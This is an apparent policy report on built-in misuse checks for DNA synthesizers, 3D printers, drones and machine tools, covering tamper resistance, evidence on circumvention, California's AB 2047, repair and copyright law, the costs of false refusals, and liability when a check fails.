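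Judging jobs on the machine has become easier since 2024, but the reasons for outside approval have hardly changed. Without a connection, even a stronger local model cannot learn about a newly discovered threat, compare jobs in different laboratories, or confirm a stranger's credentials. In Acelas and colleagues' test of customer screening, the best model relied on specialist databases, which a machine without a network could not reach.

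## Can the check withstand an owner who wants to remove it?

Wherever a check runs, the equipment it controls usually sits in the owner's building. The owner can work on that equipment in private for months and start again after each failure, and may need to succeed only once. The designer has to finish the hardware before the sale and can change only the software afterwards.

Most computer security does not have to withstand the owner, because the designer and the owner want the same thing. The lock on a phone, for example, protects its owner from thieves. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that when a chip enforces rules on its user, the user becomes a possible attacker. They warn that existing security components were designed for other threats and need new tests before anyone relies on them to enforce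 such rules. They also think some attacks on hardware are getting easier as the equipment needed becomes cheaper.

Designers therefore seldom aim for perfect security. O'Gara and colleagues define four terms that are easy to confuse:

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Tamper-proof | No relevant attacker has the skill and money to succeed |
| Tamper-resistant | Success costs more than some relevant attackers can afford, but not all |
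| Tamper-evident | An inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has interfered |
| Tamper-respondent | The device reacts to interference, for example by erasing its keys |

Whether a check counts as "tamper-proof" depends on which attackers it is meant to withstand. For equipment on general sale, the realistic aims are to make tampering harder and to ensure that it leaves evidence.

Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone inspects the machine and the owner fears getting caught. A seal that shows when someone has opened the case could therefore work well in a university laboratory that could lose its federal funding. It would do little against a person planning a pandemic, who may not care about being discovered afterwards, or on a 3D printer in a bedroom, which nobody will inspect.

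### Five layers of protection

Srimokla and Petrie combine five kinds of protection in their preliminary design for a benchtop synthesizer:

- The machine starts only if its software has a valid signature, and it rejects outdated versions.
- Each job needs a regulator's approval, as a separate processor in the machine confirms before the run.
- Each reagent cartridge contains a chip that proves the cartridge is genuine and keeps count of its use.
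- The enclosure shows visible traces if someone opens it. Opening it during a run can also stop the run and destroy the unfinished DNA.
- Sensors measure which reagents the machine dispenses and how much of each, and the processor compares the readings with the approved plan.

Srimokla and Petrie acknowledge that if the signed software fails, the whole approval system fails too. The synthesizer also has sensors because approval covers only the instructions, not what the machine's liquids and moving parts actually do. Without sensors, the processor couldn't detect whether the machine had made something other than what it was supposed to make.

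No single layer is sufficient, so the design makes an attacker defeat several at once. It also spreads enforcement across the controller, the pumps and valves, and the cartridges, none of which would work without a valid approval. Replacing the enforcement parts would therefore require rebuilding much of the synthesizer.

Software signing and approval for each job come from research on AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that can monitor everything going in and out. Breaching the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The processor could also block the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months.

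That proposal is more ambitious than the one for synthesizers. Petrie and colleagues want chips that could withstand tampering by governments, with a fully open design that rival governments could inspect. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests certifying the processor under a scheme like FIPS 140-3, a US standard for testing hardware that protects cryptographic keys. A similar certificate would fit IFP's proposal to certify synthesizers before sale.

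Srimokla and Petrie say the AI-chip methods transfer "almost directly", which would mean secure synthesizers are closer than they might appear. This is plausible for the computing parts. A synthesizer is in one way easier to protect than an AI chip, because much of the research on tamper protection concerns small, low-power devices, while AI chips draw hundreds of watts and need heavy cooling. But users have to load a synthesizer with chemicals and technicians have to service it, so nobody can simply seal it shut. The sensor layer also has no precedent in the AI-chip work. The paper describes what a secure machine might contain and includes a mock layout, but it has no prototype, cost estimate or tampering test, so it doesn't show how secure the machine would be.

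Few of these layers would suit a cheap printer, because extra sensors and a second processor would raise its price too much. Signed software and a rule that the printer accepts only approved files are more realistic, but they put fewer obstacles in the way of an owner who wants to remove the check.

### Whom the design would not stop

Srimokla and Petrie aim to stop "mid-resource attackers", such as skilled hobbyists or small teams with access to a machine shop, whom they consider most likely to misuse a synthesizer. They say the design is not secure against well-resourced states, and that a well-funded attacker with extended access could probably defeat any particular seal or sensor. The approval system also depends on the regulator keeping its signing key safe, so they suggest requiring signatures from several regulators.

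A design that stops hobbyists and small teams may not stop some of the groups that worry IFP. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, was extremely wealthy and recruited trained scientists. Its biological weapons program still failed, so money would not guarantee success against a well-protected machine.

The design also can't stop someone who builds a synthesizer from scratch. Srimokla and Petrie say the design matters only if regulated machines become the easiest option. Even a check that nobody can remove could fail to prevent harm if people can easily get a machine without one, so how often users switch to such machines matters as much as how hard the check is to remove.

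### What drone geofencing shows

DJI's old no-fly system offers some evidence because the same drones met blocks in some places and only warnings in others. Wallace and colleagues (2019) recorded DJI drones around Tampa, Florida, for 19 days with a radio sensor and compared the 258 flights they detected with DJI's map:

| DJI zone | Flights detected | Share of all flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted, where the drone would not fly without DJI's approval | 0 | 0% |
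| Authorization, where the pilot had to unlock the zone | 2 | Under 1% |
| Enhanced warning, where the pilot had to acknowledge a message | 129 | 50% |
| One or more warning zones | 227 | 88% |

The last two groups overlap. Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing is effective only if it restricts the flight in some way. The numbers fit that conclusion but do not measure how many flights the blocks prevented. Restricted zones cover places where few people would fly anyway, such as the area around a runway, while warning zones covered much of the city. Many of the flights in warning zones may also have been legal.

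The sensor detected only DJI models, which made up about 72% of the small-drone market by one estimate from 2017, so the study could not show whether pilots had switched to other brands to avoid the blocks. The absence of flights in restricted zones is also weak evidence that few DJI owners had removed the geofencing, since the sensor might have missed a modified drone.

A similar study at Daytona Beach International Airport recorded 190 DJI flights over 13 days. Some took place in an authorization zone, and the researchers could not determine why, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Study finds drones flying into danger*. The pilots might have had permission, so a flight inside a zone does not prove that the check failed.

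A later survey shows how much the blocks left uncovered. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA, used Remote ID receivers to record flights from November 2023 to November 2024, when DJI's blocks still applied in the United States. The researchers tried to match each flight near three airports with an approval from LAANC, the automated permission system:

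| Airport | Flights with no matching approval |
| --- | --- |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 47% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 68% |
| Columbus, Indiana | 81% |

Some of these pilots probably had another kind of permission. But at Daytona Beach, 161 of 335 flights also exceeded the maximum height on the FAA's map for that spot. Geofencing evidently allowed many flights that may have broken the rules, partly because its strict blocks covered only the most sensitive places.

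ASSURE considers DJI's removal of its geofencing a safety concern, but its data end two months before the change. Repeating the survey at the same airports would be a good test of what the blocks had achieved. Remote ID receivers can detect compliant drones from any manufacturer, so a repeat could also show whether the mix of brands had changed. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

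Counts of drone sightings are a poor substitute for direct evidence. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) reported a sharp rise, but more people fly drones in warm weather, and a sighting is only a report. DJI had also removed its US blocks well over a year before the article appeared.

Some owners had found ways to remove DJI's no-fly system years before DJI withdrew it. The system blocked takeoffs and would automatically land a drone that got inside a restricted zone, according to Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. DJI now says the system was always "educational", not a means of enforcement, according to The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones*, but that undersells what it did.

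DJI received more than a million requests in a year to lift its blocks temporarily, according to Mexico Business News' *Drones Cause Two-Thirds of 2024 Near-Misses at US Airports*. A quick and reliable way to get permission probably makes a check more durable, because owners with a legitimate reason don't need to break it. Without one, they may develop and share ways to break the check that people with worse intentions can use.

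### Banknotes and machine tools

Banknote detection has lasted much longer than DJI's blocks, but counterfeiting figures do not measure how much it has prevented. According to the US Secret Service, inkjet and laser printers produced about 60% of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States in 2013, up from less than 1% in 1995, while detectors were spreading through copiers and image software.

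Counterfeiting on home printers might have grown even faster without the detectors, because the printers became far cheaper and more common during those years. The government also redesigned its notes, which makes the effect of the detectors harder to isolate. The totals also don't show whether counterfeiters chose equipment without a detector. To find out, investigators would have to record which machines and software made the seized notes, then compare the share that lacked detectors with the share among ordinary users.

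Relocation detection is hard to evaluate because much of the evidence is private. Manufacturers know how many requests they get from customers to restart moved machines and how many they refuse. Even if they published those figures, a low number of refusals could mean that the detector deterred smugglers or that smugglers bought other machines. A fair test would compare how often similar machines with and without the detector end up with forbidden users, but investigators find only some of the diverted machines.

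Buyers can avoid relocation detection by choosing other machine tools. Older machines without it can stay in service for decades, and not every manufacturer fits it. After Western countries tightened sanctions in 2022, Russian buyers turned heavily to Chinese machine tools. They were responding to the loss of Western supplies in general, so the shift does not measure the effect of relocation detection, but it does show that a determined buyer can switch suppliers. The controls could still help if the replacement is less precise or harder to maintain.

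None of this evidence measures how many users moved to unprotected machines, so anyone estimating what a new check would prevent should assume that some users will switch.

### California's abandoned penalty

Where the hardware is weak, a law against removing the check could discourage owners from trying. The June draft of California's AB 2047 would have made it a misdemeanor to knowingly disable or circumvent a printer's blocking technology "with intent to manufacture firearms". The draft would also have criminalized knowingly distributing modified versions of approved printers to help people make guns illegally. The California Police Chiefs Association argued that these penalties would help keep the safeguards effective, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's analysis.

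The committee's staff asked what "circumvent" covered and whether any modification of a printer would count. They also noted that the ban on distribution applied to any modified printer, even if its check still worked. But they thought the law was unlikely to apply to hobbyists, because prosecutors would have to prove intent connected with making guns.

Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reported in May that EFF had warned the penalty would effectively criminalize open-source firmware. That concern was more justified under the early drafts. Judging by the bill digests on CalMatters, the ban on distributing modified printers originally applied even without a criminal purpose, and lawmakers added that requirement in May. After that, someone who shared modified firmware to improve print quality would have had a fairly strong defense, though perhaps not one certain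 enough to make them feel safe.

The penalty was then removed, apparently in the amendments of July 2, two days after the Public Safety Committee's hearing. The final act adds only to the Civil Code, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026). It regulates the sale of printers but not what owners do to them afterwards. An owner who removes the check therefore does not violate the act, but could not lawfully sell the printer once the ban begins.

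California also dropped a requirement for manufacturers. The state's standards under the June draft would have required software that substantially reduced "foreseeable circumvention attempts", and required the developer to test it. The enacted version leaves this to the Department of Justice, which will start from ASTM's standard. The committee's staff had heard that ASTM would publish that standard a few months before September 2028, which suggests that more work was planned than the trade press believed.

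The act defines blocking technology as measures "capable of ensuring" that a printer will not run an unchecked job. How much tamper resistance it requires may depend on how the department reads that phrase. A check that any owner can delete in a few minutes arguably does not ensure that unchecked jobs are blocked. If the department reads the phrase strictly, manufacturers will have to lock their firmware. A looser reading would allow a check that works on the printer as sold but that owners can remove.

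### Copyright and the right to repair

Federal copyright law may discourage some tampering even without a state penalty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, which can include a machine's firmware. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. Since 2015, one exemption has let owners of 3D printers bypass locks that restrict which printing materials they can use. The current version, from October 2024, covers only the use of alternative materials.

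Another exemption allows people to bypass locks to diagnose, maintain or repair consumer devices. Neither exemption seems to cover removing a gun check, because the check does not restrict materials and a printer that won't print a gun part is not broken. The exemptions also protect only the act of bypassing a lock, not the sale of tools for doing it.

But Section 1201 is an awkward way to protect a safety check. The manufacturer would usually have to sue its own customer, since criminal penalties apply only to willful violations committed for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Courts also disagree about which locks the law covers. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), the Sixth Circuit declined to apply it to a chip that made office printers reject other companies' toner, partly because the printer's owner could already read the software. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California,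 took a broader view in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), holding that bypassing a lock can be unlawful even without copyright infringement. Legal protection for an authenticated cartridge could therefore depend on the state and on how the manufacturer wrote the software.

Repair laws can make a check harder to protect. New York and California require manufacturers of many consumer electronics to supply parts, tools and instructions to owners and independent repairers. New York's law does not require them to provide passwords or other means of overriding security features, so a manufacturer could probably support repairs without helping anyone remove a check. Oregon and Colorado go further by restricting parts pairing, in which a device rejects replacement parts that the manufacturer has not authorized, much as a device with authenticated components does.

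This conflict helps explain why iFixit and Repair.org, two prominent supporters of repair rights, opposed AB 2047. Legislators could reduce the conflict by requiring manufacturers to let independent repairers replace ordinary parts while keeping the check locked. For example, a printer might accept any motor or heater but only an approved control board. The manufacturer would still need to supply that board at a fair price for as long as people used the printer.

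Synthesizers raise fewer of these problems because repair laws mostly cover consumer products, and laboratories often rely on the manufacturer for service. Even so, a sealed machine can be costly to maintain. O'Gara and colleagues note that enclosures around AI chips could prevent operators from fixing faulty hardware. Authorized technicians would need a way to open a sealed synthesizer and have it resealed.

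### Open firmware and self-built machines

Marlin and Klipper, two open-source firmware programs common on 3D printers, use version 3 of the GNU General Public License. The license normally requires a company that sells a consumer product containing the software to give buyers what they need to install their own versions. A printer that accepted only the manufacturer's signed firmware would conflict with this requirement, so the manufacturer would have to use different firmware or perhaps put the check in a separate component. The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the license, also opposed the California bill.

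This objection is stronger than the claim that the bill would have made hobbyists criminals, because it still applied after the penalty was removed. If California requires a locked check, manufacturers may abandon the programs that made cheap printers possible. If the check doesn't have to be locked, buyers can install firmware without it, and the law will mainly affect people who keep the original firmware.

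It is even harder to impose the check on printers that people build themselves. The coalition of technology and civil rights groups that opposed AB 2047 pointed out that people can make a printer from commonly available components. California's act applies to printers that someone sells or transfers for payment, so it would not cover one that a hobbyist built and kept. It is less clear whether the act covers kits, because it does not define when a box of parts counts as a printer.

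Building a capable DNA synthesizer is much harder than building a printer, and the machines that make longer sequences depend on their manufacturers' own reagents. A locked synthesizer is therefore more likely than a locked printer to be the easiest option left. The timing is also better for synthesizers. O'Gara and colleagues warn that each year of delay adds to the stock of unprotected AI chips. Delay also adds to the stock of unprotected printers, which will probably stay on sale without a check until at least 2029. The federal rule for new synthesizers, however, should take effect before there are many long-sequence machines to switch to.

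## What false refusals cost

Even a very accurate check can be wrong most of the times it refuses a job, because harmful jobs are so rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a check examines one million jobs, ten of which are harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful jobs and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones:

| | Refused | Allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful jobs | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
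| Harmless jobs | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

The check turns away about 105 harmless jobs for each harmful one it stops, so fewer than 1% of its refusals are correct. Catching all ten harmful jobs would barely change that share. Cutting false refusals to 100 would help much more, but about nine in ten refusals would still be wrong.

A flagged job is still much more likely to be harmful than an unchecked one, with a chance of about 1 in 106 rather than 1 in 100,000. Whether that is high enough to justify a refusal depends on how much harm comes from refusing a harmless job and from running a harmful one.

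### When to refuse

Let p be the probability that a job is harmful, H the harm it would do, and C the cost of refusing it if it is harmless. Allowing the job costs pH on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p)C. Refusing is better when

pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + H)

H should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent. If someone could easily buy a gun instead, blocking the print prevents less harm, so the threshold for refusing should be higher.

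The examples below are illustrative. The DNA figures come from RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), which estimates that each lost order costs the EU about €1,000 and that a pandemic like Covid-19 would cost it €12 trillion to €28 trillion. The gun figures are based on an assumption that one printed gun in 1,000 causes an additional death, and on a value of $14.1 million per death, which the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, uses in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026).

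| Job | Cost of a false refusal | Harm if allowed | Refuse if the chance of harm is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA order that might start a pandemic | €1,000 | €12 trillion | 1 in 12 billion |
| Hobbyist's part that might belong to a gun | $50 | $14,100 | About 1 in 280 |
| Small firm's part that might belong to a gun | $500 | $14,100 | About 1 in 30 |

A DNA supplier should therefore be extremely strict about sequences from potential pandemic viruses. A printer can be lenient with most parts, because the chance that a shelf bracket belongs to a gun is far below 1 in 280. Flagged parts are harder to decide. At the 1 in 106 chance from the opening example, the printer should refuse the hobbyist's part but print the small firm's. A printer can't measure how much a refusal harms its owner, which is a good reason to let owners ask for a review.

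For pandemics, the formula can give absurd answers. In the opening example, about one in two million of the jobs that pass the check is harmful. If only one in 1,000 of those would start a pandemic, the chance that a passed job starts one is one in two billion. That is still above the threshold, so by the formula the supplier should refuse every order, including those that passed. But this would cost far more than €1,000 per order, because it would end the research that produces vaccines. Baum and colleagues reject even the milder policy of refusing all unknown DNA, since researchers routinely use new sequences as linkers and spacers.

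The bigger problem is that p and H are guesses. RAND Europe expects mandatory screening of DNA orders in the EU to bring an average net benefit of €3.5 billion a year (the €4.6 billion in its summary is the figure for 2036). But its 90% range runs from a loss of €400 million to a gain of €14 billion. The estimate relies on forecasters who put the annual chance of a biological event as bad as Covid-19 at about 1.5%. If the chance in 2027 were below 0.06%, the policy would cost more than it saved. Sentinel Bio, which wants wider screening, helped pay for the study.

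The formula is therefore better for comparing kinds of jobs than for setting an exact threshold. Pandemic viruses would still rank above gun parts even if the guesses were very far off, but the choice between the hobbyist and the small firm would not hold up under errors that large.

### Delay and expense in DNA screening

Suppliers currently refuse fewer than 0.001% of DNA orders by mistake, according to RAND Europe. They screen voluntarily and face no legal risk for filling an order that breaks the screening rules. RAND Europe asked people responsible for compliance and legal risk at screening companies what would happen if governments intervened. The respondents expected suppliers to flag 0.5% to 4% of orders and release 95% to 99% of those after review. Based on their answers, RAND Europe forecasts that suppliers would wrongly refuse 0.01% to 0.11% of all orders, at least ten times the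 current rate.

Most of the expense comes from reviewing orders rather than refusing them. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) reported that most of the cost of sequence screening came from ambiguous orders, which a highly trained person has to judge. Rose and colleagues cite older work in which suppliers flagged about 5% of orders and spent several hours reviewing each one. The software itself costs little, as AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) also notes.

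Newer figures are lower. In Acelas and colleagues' test of AI-assisted customer checks, a person working alone took 15.6 minutes per customer, and the best AI model and a human reviewer together took 2.5 minutes. These times cover only the first decision. If the reviewer asks for a grant letter or a biosafety approval, the order has to wait for the customer to find it.

Suppliers disagree about how much the cost of screening matters. In the interviews for *Screening State of Play*, a few said staff time was their largest screening cost, while three of those with their own screening databases did not think their procedures were too costly. Many who noticed the cost considered it reasonable compared with the cost of making a dangerous sequence.

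The wider cost to research could be larger. RAND Europe puts the average cost of mandatory screening in the EU at €660 million a year:

| Cost | Average per year |
| --- | --- |
| Research delayed, changed, abandoned or moved abroad | €310 million |
| Screening by suppliers | €270 million |
| Researchers' time and paperwork | €69 million |
| Government administration and enforcement | About €19 million |

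False refusals seem to account for a small part of the expected drop in DNA orders. RAND Europe expects orders to fall by 0.6% because of higher prices, discouraged researchers and projects leaving the EU. That is at least five times the share of orders that suppliers would wrongly refuse. The cost of ordering DNA would rise by about 20%, but DNA is usually less than 1% of a research budget, so research costs would rise by at most 0.2%. The policy's costs would exceed its benefits only if more than 11% of current research stopped or left the EU.

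### Vaccine and pathogen researchers

These averages don't show how unevenly false refusals affect users. All the false alarms in SecureDNA's test came from unlisted viral strains or mutants. A virologist studying new strains could therefore have orders refused repeatedly, while someone who works with yeast may never have one refused.

Baum and colleagues estimate that their system would wrongly deny only about four sequences a day worldwide. They also expect about 50 legitimate requests a day for sequences that are on the controlled list, and the researchers making those requests would need permission before they could work. For vaccine research, the delay in getting permission probably matters more than the detector's errors.

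Delay could be especially harmful in an outbreak. Carter and colleagues point out that synthetic DNA helped scientists develop tests and vaccines quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic. A check might wrongly flag the DNA sequence of a newly discovered relative of a controlled virus when laboratories need it urgently. However, there seems to be no published case of screening delaying a vaccine, and no public data on how long flagged orders usually wait.

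A delay is also worse on a benchtop synthesizer. Carter and colleagues expect speed to be a main reason to buy one, so a laboratory that waits two days for approval loses much of what it paid for.

### Drones, machine tools and printed parts

DJI's no-fly zones created a lot of work for pilots with permission to fly. If each of the million or so unlock requests in a year took five minutes, which is only a guess, pilots spent about 83,000 hours on them. Refusing a roof inspector, who could come back the next day, did far less harm than refusing a team searching for a missing child. The average harm per refusal is a poor guide for equipment that emergency services use, because a few refusals may account for most of the total.

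The losses from relocation detection on machine tools are more predictable. A factory that plans a move can arrange for the manufacturer to restart the machine, so it may lose little production. If the detector disables a machine that nobody has moved, production stops until the manufacturer responds. Manufacturers do not appear to publish how often this happens or how long customers wait.

Few, if any, 3D printer owners have a machine that blocks gun parts, so there is little experience of false refusals to draw on. A hobbyist who prints 200 parts a year would get one false refusal every five years at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and one every 50 years at the 1 in 10,000 that Columbia suggests. A print shop that runs 100 jobs every day would get about 37 a year at the higher rate and four at the lower.

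False refusals would be concentrated in certain jobs, because a check that mistakes a particular tube for a gun barrel will probably refuse it every time. A hobbyist can redesign the part or give up on it, but a small business that sells the tube could lose a whole product line. Prop makers and people who restore old machinery might have this problem often, even if the average error rate were very low.

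A printer can also refuse harmless jobs because it cannot reach the checking service. Fabbaloo's *New York Proposal to Regulate 3D Printers Could Disrupt Manufacturing* (2026) notes that many companies keep their printers offline for security or legal reasons. It infers from an early version of New York's bill that printers would need a connection to a central database. An offline printer set to block any job it cannot check would then refuse every job, however accurate the detection software was.

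### The same problem in cars

Car safety has the best public analysis of this problem. In 2021 Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require technology in new cars that detects drunk or impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The rule was due in November 2024, but as of February 2026 NHTSA had not proposed one, partly because the technology would stop too many sober drivers.

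Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warned that even 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both wrongly blocked drivers and missed drunk drivers. By its own figures, the total would be 227 million, or 0.1% of all trips. Ann Carlson, then the agency's acting head, had earlier given a figure closer to that, a million false positives a day from nearly one billion daily trips, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA proposes standard to curb impaired driving*.

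NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or roughly one trip in 1,800. If the detector were right 99.9% of the time for both sober and drunk drivers, it would correctly stop about 127 million trips and wrongly stop 227 million, so about 36% of its refusals would be right. The figure in the opening example was 1% because the harmful jobs there were much rarer than drunk driving.

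Deaths from alcohol-impaired driving cost society about $165 billion in 2023, or roughly $1,300 per impaired trip. Under the formula for refusing, a 99.9% accurate detector would be worth having if each wrong refusal cost a sober driver less than about $730. At 99% accuracy, the limit would be about $70.

So 99.9% accuracy might be good enough on average, even with hundreds of millions of errors. But NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to it. Drivers may also judge the system by the trips it wrongly blocks, some of which would be to a hospital, rather than by its average effect. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year would be wrongly blocked from driving about once a year at 99.9% accuracy and ten times a year at 99%.

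The consequences of a refusal also depend on when it happens. NHTSA thinks that preventing an impaired driver from setting off is likely to work, but warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. For the same reason, a drone should complete as many of its checks as possible before takeoff.

### Remedies and their price

Human review adds a third option between refusing a job and allowing it. Suppose a job has probability p of being harmful, refusing a legitimate job costs C, and allowing a harmful one costs H. If a review costs R and always gives the right answer, it is better than refusing when R < (1 − p)C and better than allowing when R < pH. RAND Europe assumes that reviewing a flagged order costs €100, compared with €1,000 for losing it. On those figures, a review is better than an immediate refusal unless the order is more than 90% likely to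 be harmful, and few flagged orders would come close to that.

Human review could make sense even for printers. If checking a flagged part cost $14, about as much as the manual customer check in Acelas and colleagues' test, reviewing all the flags in the opening example would cost around $14,000, or 1.4 cents for each of the million jobs. But the manufacturer would have to pay for reviewers long after selling the printer, and the owner would have to let a stranger see the file.

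A supplier can also avoid reviewing the same sequence twice. One company in *Screening State of Play* keeps a list of sequences that its staff have already cleared. This saves time, but if staff clear a sequence by mistake, it can then pass automatically in later orders.

Exemption certificates go further by letting researchers get approval before they place an order. With SecureDNA's tokens, a laboratory developing a flu vaccine could select the 1918 influenza virus from a menu and ask its biosafety officer for approval. Every member of the laboratory could then order the virus's sequences or make them on a benchtop machine. A token for a whole laboratory can also cover new strains not yet in public databases, which should prevent some false alarms.

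The direct cost is low, since each user needs only a security key for $20 to $30 or an authentication app. Finding a trustworthy officer to approve the token is harder. If someone misuses a valid token, the sequence check will not stop them. SecureDNA therefore notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact whenever someone uses a token to order a controlled sequence.

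A central list of approved customers would be simpler, but the US government rejected the idea in its 2010 guidance. According to Epstein and colleagues, suppliers would have had to share their customer lists, and the central list would have needed updating too often. With tokens, suppliers don't have to share those lists because researchers present the approval themselves.

Appeals are useful when a mistake would otherwise recur, as with the business that makes tubes. An appeal needs a reviewer with the authority to change the result and a deadline for answering. California's June draft would have set standards for false refusals, but the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis mentions no way for an owner to contest one. An appeal is easier if the owner knows why the check refused the job, but Rose and colleagues warn that detailed explanations could help people with bad intentions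 defeat DNA screening. A supplier may therefore have to give the full reasons only to a biosafety officer.

Warnings barely inconvenience the user, so they make sense at much lower probabilities of harm than refusals do. In its test, SecureDNA returned only an alert for 0.57% of the genes, about twice the share it would have denied. NHTSA is studying a dashboard warning for impaired drivers. Warnings cannot replace a block on DNA from a pandemic virus, because someone who intends harm will ignore them. A warning is probably enough for a part that vaguely resembles a piece of a gun.

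### Who pays

Suppliers often pass screening costs on to customers. Seven of the organizations interviewed for *Screening State of Play* pass on at least some of the cost of screening or of handling import and export rules. RAND Europe expects the burden to be relatively heavier for smaller suppliers, because large ones can spread the cost of specialist staff over many orders.

Small laboratories have a similar disadvantage. A large university already has a biosafety officer and a legal department, whereas a start-up may have to hire an outside firm to vet its work. Acelas and colleagues add that researchers with little public record, including those early in their careers or in poorer countries, may wait longer or face more suspicion. AI will not fully solve this, because it searches the same public record as a human reviewer. In Acelas and colleagues' test, accuracy was highest for European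 customers, possibly because English-language sources document them better.

Hobbyists have the least protection from false refusals. The industry exemptions in the June draft of AB 2047 did not cover the cheap printers that hobbyists buy. A manufacturer may also respond much faster to a factory that threatens to cancel an order for 50 machines than to someone with one $250 printer. The California Rifle & Pistol Association argued that the bill would raise printer prices and hurt small businesses and education, though the committee's analysis includes no cost estimate from the group.

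At RAND Europe's figure of €100 per review and its forecast flag rates, reviewing every flagged DNA order would cost between €0.50 and €4 per order placed. That is small compared with the price of a long gene, but it could noticeably raise the price of a single short strand. The public gets most of the benefit of preventing an attack, so there is a good case for publicly funding part of the cost.

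## Who is liable when a check fails

In a hypothetical case set in New York in 2030, after the ban on selling printers without blocking technology has begun, a man buys a compliant printer and downloads a file for a pistol frame. The printer's detection software, which the manufacturer licenses from a screening company, compares the file with the state's library of gun designs. The design has been online for six months, but nobody has added it to the library, so the software allows the print. The man finishes the gun, robs a shop and wounds the clerk.

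No reported decision seems to involve a machine that assessed a harmful job, let it through and so contributed to an injury. The clerk's lawyers would have to argue from cases about factory machines, airport security and background checks. American tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, also varies by state, so any prediction is rough.

### The user and the owner

The robber is plainly liable. He has also committed a crime. New York's new legislation makes it a felony to manufacture a ghost gun or a major component of a firearm, as Barros Farrar notes. But he probably has little money to pay damages, and liability insurance normally excludes deliberate harm. Suing the user works better when the damage is modest and the user can pay. The pilot whose drone hit the firefighting plane over Los Angeles pleaded guilty and agreed to pay for the repairs.

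If the printer belonged to a school or a library, the clerk could allege negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous thing to someone the owner knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it. Letting a student use a printer would not be enough, but switching off the check or ignoring a warning that the student kept trying to print gun files might be. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit as part of their jobs, but printing a gun for a robbery would rarely count as part of a job.

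### The machine's maker

Many American courts call a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. A single miss does not prove a defect. The clerk would have to show that a better check was practical and would have caught this frame, perhaps with evidence that rival printers blocked it using lists updated every week. California law is more favorable to claimants, because once they show that the design helped cause the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

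Makers also have to design for misuse they can reasonably foresee. A company that has fitted its 3D printers with a check for gun parts would struggle to argue that it could not foresee someone printing them.

The maker's better defense is that the robber caused the injury, not the printer. Courts have often treated a deliberate crime as an intervening act that frees earlier parties from liability. After the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, victims sued fertilizer manufacturers, arguing that the companies could have made their products harder to detonate. Federal appeals courts rejected both claims.

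In 2003, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims over the attacks of September 11, 2001. The plaintiffs accused airlines and security companies of careless passenger screening, and Boeing of making cockpit doors that hijackers could get through. Most of the cases later settled without a final ruling on fault.

Fertilizer is made for growing crops, while passenger screening and locked cockpit doors exist partly to keep attackers out. This difference matters because under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a crime does not excuse a careless party if the risk of that crime was what made the conduct careless. A printer with a gun check is more like the cockpit door than the fertilizer, because the check is there to prevent misuse.

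To win, the clerk must also show that the printer maker owed the clerk a duty of care. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no general duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because it feared unlimited liability. A printer maker would rely heavily on that decision.

### The screening company and the hazard list

Someone who takes on a task to protect other people can be liable for doing it carelessly, even to people they have no contract with. The claimant usually must show that the carelessness increased the danger, that someone relied on the work, or that the defendant had taken over another party's duty to the claimant.

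The clerk would struggle to meet the first two exceptions, because a check that misses a gun leaves the public no worse off than if the printer had no check, and the clerk had never heard of the screening company. The claim is stronger if the printer's maker owed the clerk a duty and left detection entirely to the screening company. New York courts apply these exceptions narrowly.

The supplier of the hazard list could also be liable, though it may seem even further removed from the harm. In the closest decided case, the US Air Force had failed to report a former airman's conviction for domestic violence to the FBI's background-check database. He passed checks, bought guns and killed 26 people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017. A federal judge found the government 60% responsible, more than the gunman, and awarded over $230 million. The government later settled for $144.5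 million. The case shows that an organization can be liable for someone else's crime if it fails to supply an entry to a list. However, the Air Force had clear instructions to report convictions, while perhaps nobody had a duty to report a new gun file.

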